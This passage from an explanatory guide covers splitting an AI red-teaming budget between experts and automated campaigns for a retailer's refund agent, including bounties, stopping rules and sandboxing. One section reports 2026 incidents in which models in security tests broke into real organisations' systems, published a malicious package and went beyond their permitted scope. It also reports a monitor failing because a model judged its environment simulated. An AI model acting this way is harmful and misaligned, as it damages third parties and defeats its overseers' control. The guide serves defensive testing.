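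Repairs can become the next bottleneck. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and needed systems to remove duplicate reports, assign the work, and test and release the patches. Pesoli and colleagues argue that open-source projects are least able to handle this work, because volunteers often check reports in their own time while outsiders can generate more with little effort. The retailer has a milder version of the problem if its campaign finds 60 failures and its developers can fix five a month.

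#### Bounties

A company can also pay outsiders for each valid report. Google's programme for outside researchers, which covers ordinary software such as Android and Chrome, paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. Such totals don't measure how many hours the researchers worked.

A bounty also reflects what a buyer will pay for a flaw, which can be very different from what it cost to find. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for iPhone exploits that Apple didn't know about. The offer was for a working attack that nobody else had, and a report of an ordinary bug would be worth far less.

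A bounty moves the cost of unsuccessful searching from the retailer to the people who search, but the retailer still pays to check each report. Suppose it pays $500 for each new failure and, as with Firefox, only about one report in five is valid. At $25 per check, each failure costs about $625, a little more than in the first simulated campaign. If the bounty attracts hundreds of machine-written reports and only one in 50 is valid, the cost per failure rises to $1,750.

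#### Keeping the right records

The retailer needs more than a total bill and a list of failures to compare its rounds of testing. Pesoli and colleagues recommend recording the number of findings before and after removing duplicates, how many of the findings people confirmed, and how severe the confirmed ones were. They also recommend recording the hours spent checking, the cost of failed runs, the work of building tools and the time until the first useful finding. For the refund agent, an employee could note when each check starts and ends in the same log as the verdict. After a hundred checks, the retailer could replace the invented $25 with a measured figure.

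## Dividing a test budget between the two

Suppose the retailer has $60,000 to test a new version of its refund agent. The plan below splits the money between experts and automated campaigns, because spending it all on experts would leave nothing to repeat the tests after an update, and with automated campaigns alone, nobody would be looking for harms that the grid omits.

No published experiment appears to have compared ways of dividing such a budget, so the sums are judgements based on the retailer's invented prices. The closest support comes from Yu and colleagues' review of 44 papers on fuzzing ordinary software, in which people took part while the fuzzer was running or language models took over such work. Some people only watched for blind spots, while others steered the fuzzer by supplying inputs, changing priorities or dropping unproductive paths. Yu and colleagues see clear benefits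 but warn that expert labour is expensive and hard to extend to large programs.

### One release, step by step

| Step | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Write the specification and build an isolated test copy** | $8,000 | 160 staff hours at $50 |
| **2. Let experts explore** | $15,000 | 120 expert hours at $125 |
| **3. Turn their findings into seeds and grid cells** | $10,000 | 200 staff hours |
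| **4. Run automated campaigns** | $10,400 | 6,000 conversations and the checking |
| **5. Return unexplained failures to the experts** | $5,000 | 40 expert hours |
| **6. Keep confirmed failures as regression tests** | $2,600 | 40 staff hours and three full replays |
| **7. Sample real conversations after launch** | $4,000 | 80 staff hours |
| **Reserve** | $5,000 | More of whatever is working best |

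The specification comes first because every later step depends on it. The developers and staff from the returns desk and the legal department go through old disputes and agree on what the agent should have done. They notice that the policy doesn't forbid a second refund for the same boots, so they add a rule. If they noticed this only after the campaigns, someone would have to judge thousands of conversations again.

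Before the experts start, a developer sends the agent 200 plain requests for forbidden refunds and checks the payment log. This costs $40 in model fees, which can come from the reserve. If a plain request is enough to get a forbidden refund, the developers should fix that before paying experts $125 an hour to find it.

A fraud investigator, a security specialist and someone who has worked at a returns desk for years then each spend 40 hours testing the agent. They do this before the campaigns so that the attack search and the simulated customers can build on what they find. The returns specialist, for example, knows that customers often quote a promise from a shop employee, such as "your colleague told me it would be fine".

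In the third step, the staff use that observation to add a seed, or starting example, to the attack search (an invented promise) and a new column to the grid for simulated customers (a promise that an honest customer misremembers). They also build the simulator, and they try out the judge on the experts' conversations, which already have human verdicts. They will have to check the judge again on the campaigns' output.

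The 6,000 automated conversations consist of 2,000 from the attack search, 3,000 with simulated customers chosen by the planner and 1,000 with simulated customers chosen at random. The random ones give the retailer a failure rate that the planner's choices haven't distorted. Half of the attack search starts without the experts' seeds, because it might otherwise only elaborate on their ideas. Model fees come to $1,200, checking 300 flagged conversations costs $7,500, and reviewing a sample of the conversations that the judge passed costs about $1,700.

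Some of the confirmed failures will have no obvious cause. Suppose 14 of them involve gifts, and the staff can't tell why the agent fails. An expert works out that gift recipients have a good reason to return an item but didn't place the order, so the agent, trying to help, reveals the buyer's address. The policy needs a rule for gifts, and the grid needs cells for people who return them. The experts can use any remaining hours on parts of the grid where the search has stalled, because automated fuzzers rarely show why they are stuck, as Yu and colleagues point out.

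If the tests have produced 50 distinct confirmed failures by then, replaying each one 20 times costs $200 in fees. The sixth step's budget covers three such rounds and the work of writing the tests. The retailer should run them after any change to the model, instructions, tools or filters. It should also hide about a third of the wordings from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the agent until it passes the tests they can see. These tests only check for known failures, so the retailer should also look for new ones after a major change. Srivastava and colleagues likewise recommend repeating red-teaming, especially after a change to an application's structure.

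After launch, an employee reads 320 real conversations a month for three months, at five minutes each. Half are a random sample, which shows how often failures occur. The other half are conversations where failures are more likely, such as complaints, refunds and very long chats. Whenever a failure fits no cell in the grid, the staff add a cell for it and test that cell in the next campaign.

### Which method suits which failure

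| Kind of failure | Start with | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel attacks** | Security experts with few restrictions | An attack search that starts from what they find |
| **Known attacks in many variants** | Automated attack search | Regression tests |
| **Policy breaches under ordinary pressure** | Simulated-user fuzzing | Real conversations |
| **Rare random failures** | Thousands of repeated runs with scripted checks | Checks on the live payment log |
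| **Harms that need expert knowledge** | Specialists in the subject | A program that generates more questions for them to judge |
| **Failures specific to a language or group** | Testers who speak the language or belong to the group | Simulated users checked against them |

The recommendation in the first row is the least certain. OpenAI says its trained automated attackers have found strategies that its human testers had not, so a company with a strong automated attack search might start with both methods. The recommendations in the second and fourth rows are more certain because those tests mostly require volume, which a program provides cheaply.

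Translating English tests is not enough for the last row. Srivastava and colleagues cite JailBench, a Chinese-language set of attacks for testing language models, which exposed weaknesses that test sets centred on English had missed. A retailer with Tagalog-speaking customers could pay two of them to write complaints in their own words, then use those complaints to correct the simulator.

### When the split should change

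A small internal tool doesn't justify a grid or a trained simulator. Suppose 30 employees at a retailer use a tool that summarises return requests, and each reads the original request before acting. The retailer could spend about $3,000 on ten hours with an expert, 20 hours of staff deliberately misusing the tool, and 500 automated conversations. Building a full simulation campaign would cost several times as much.

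For a public chatbot that answers questions but can't take actions, the retailer should move money from attack testing to simulated customers, tests in more languages and sampling of live conversations. Tricking this chatbot into a silly remark does limited harm, but if it misstates the return deadline to one customer in 50, it will mislead 4,000 people in every 200,000 conversations. If the chatbot gives medical or legal advice, much of that money should go to specialists instead.

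An agent that moves large sums needs more expert attack testing. At a retailer whose agent handles 200,000 conversations a month, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations happens twice a month. If each failure loses a $40 refund, the retailer loses $80 a month. If the agent also pays suppliers and each failure wrongly pays a $30,000 invoice, the loss is $60,000 a month, and the retailer can justify days of expert work to find the cause. It should also spend money on limits outside the model, such as a payment system that rejects any new bank account until an employee approves it, and have the experts attack those limits too.

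### When to stop

Running out of money is a reason to stop, but it isn't evidence that the tests have found most of the failures. The retailer should set stopping rules before testing begins, so that nobody can end a round early because the results are inconvenient. The thresholds below are suggestions for this example.

The experts stop when both of these conditions hold:

- At least two people have tried every route on the map of possible attacks.
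- The last 24 hours of expert time, which cost $3,000, have produced no new serious failure.

The first condition prevents the team from stopping because one person has run out of ideas.

For automated campaigns, the retailer runs batches of 500 conversations, and each batch costs about $725, including 25 checks. The retailer stops after two consecutive batches reveal no new distinct failure, provided the second uses a different simulator or attacking model. It can still stop too early, because a new failure that appears in one conversation in 500 will be missed by 1,000 conversations about 14% of the time. The estimates of unseen failures described earlier can help the retailer decide when to stop if the batches include enough random conversations.

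The retailer can use the same records to decide how to spend its reserve. Suppose the last three fuzzing batches cost $2,175 and found one new failure, while the last 24 expert hours cost $3,000 and found two of similar severity. The experts cost less per failure, at $1,500, so the next $3,000 should go to expert testing.

If the agent still reveals a stranger's address in 3 of 20 replays, the retailer has to fix that and retest before launch, even if the failure first appeared long ago and the final batch of tests produced no new ones.

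#### Signs that the programme is going wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Most findings share one cause** | The search keeps earning rewards from a known weakness | Fix the weakness in the test copy or limit its share of the budget |
| **No new types, but many cells are still empty** | The generator is stuck | Change the model or ask experts for new seeds |
| **Experts keep rewording one attack** | They are doing work that a script could do | Give the attack to the search and the experts a new route |
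| **Flags increase but confirmed failures don't** | The search is exploiting the judge's mistakes | Label a new sample and correct the judge |
| **Real failures fit no cell** | The grid is out of date | Revise it before the next campaign |

A generator that is stuck can look like one that has found every type of failure. To tell them apart, the retailer can run 200 conversations with a different generator, which costs about $290 including checking. If the second generator soon finds new types of failure, the first was stuck.

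A fuzzer sometimes stalls because the next step needs several events in the right order. Yu and colleagues describe experts who write an intermediate input by hand so that the fuzzer can continue. Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes only when a customer has exchanged an item and then returned the replacement. An expert can play out the exchange, save the conversation and let the fuzzer search from there.

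### Keeping the test away from real systems

The retailer's first step includes an isolated copy because tests can cause real damage. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. They were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment.

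In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it identified its target as real.

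That review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to complete their task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

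OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website in Irregular's tests, again because a fictional name matched a real one. Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a reader of 300 randomly chosen transcripts has at least a 97% chance of seeing none. Outsiders can't check the figure, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not disclose the total number of incidents.

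A different kind of incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model registered accounts with outside services. The instructions named the systems the models could attack and some they could not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

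In the Hugging Face incident, the models got past isolation that OpenAI had tested. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited unknown flaws in a service for installing software, and the company was not running its monitors of model reasoning on these tests. Difficult tasks contributed to the problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their improvised message board.

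Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for partners who test its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. They don't apply to ordinary customers, and a refund agent is much less dangerous. But the agent can send money and messages, and the attack search is a program whose job is to get around restrictions. The retailer could adapt the practices like this:

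1. **Block the internet.** Allow a connection only to the model provider, and keep the access keys outside the test environment.
2. **Use fake services.** Replace the payment system, email and courier's tracking page with copies that can't reach anyone.
3. **Check before every run.** Try to open an outside page and make sure that it fails. Check invented company names each time too, because someone may have registered a matching website since the last run.
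4. **State limits as instructions.** Write "do not contact any system outside this list" instead of "you have no internet access", which may be false.
5. **Make sure the task is possible.** Give the attacking program permission to stop and report that it can't continue.
6. **Watch the run live.** Have a monitor compare actions and network traffic with the permitted scope, end the run after a violation and alert a person.

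The monitor needs to check more than the model's stated reasoning. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Newer models also still need containment. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

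### What rules and standards require

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and its safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk" under Article 55 of the Act.

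The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that it does not cover AI systems. It therefore applies to signatories such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not to a retailer that builds a refund agent on one of their models. The retailer still has to check the EU AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, which vary with a system's purpose.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes both human and automated methods but does not prescribe a split. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists red-teaming, adversarial testing and simulations among the code's evaluations. People or programs can do the first two. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds human uplift studies, which need human participants because they measure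 how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also describes a requirement for independent outside evaluators. Neither source specifies how many expert hours or simulated conversations are enough.

NAAIMES (2026), evaluation guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming, even where testers can automate it. For problems specific to agents, such as reliability and setting up isolated environments, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and several other publications.

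NIST's ARIA programme, whose pilot is described at the start, evaluates applications but does not set a legal standard for them. The retailer could copy the pilot's mix of attackers and ordinary users by running a small trial with hired red teamers and a few dozen real customers. It could then compare the customers' conversations with its simulated ones.
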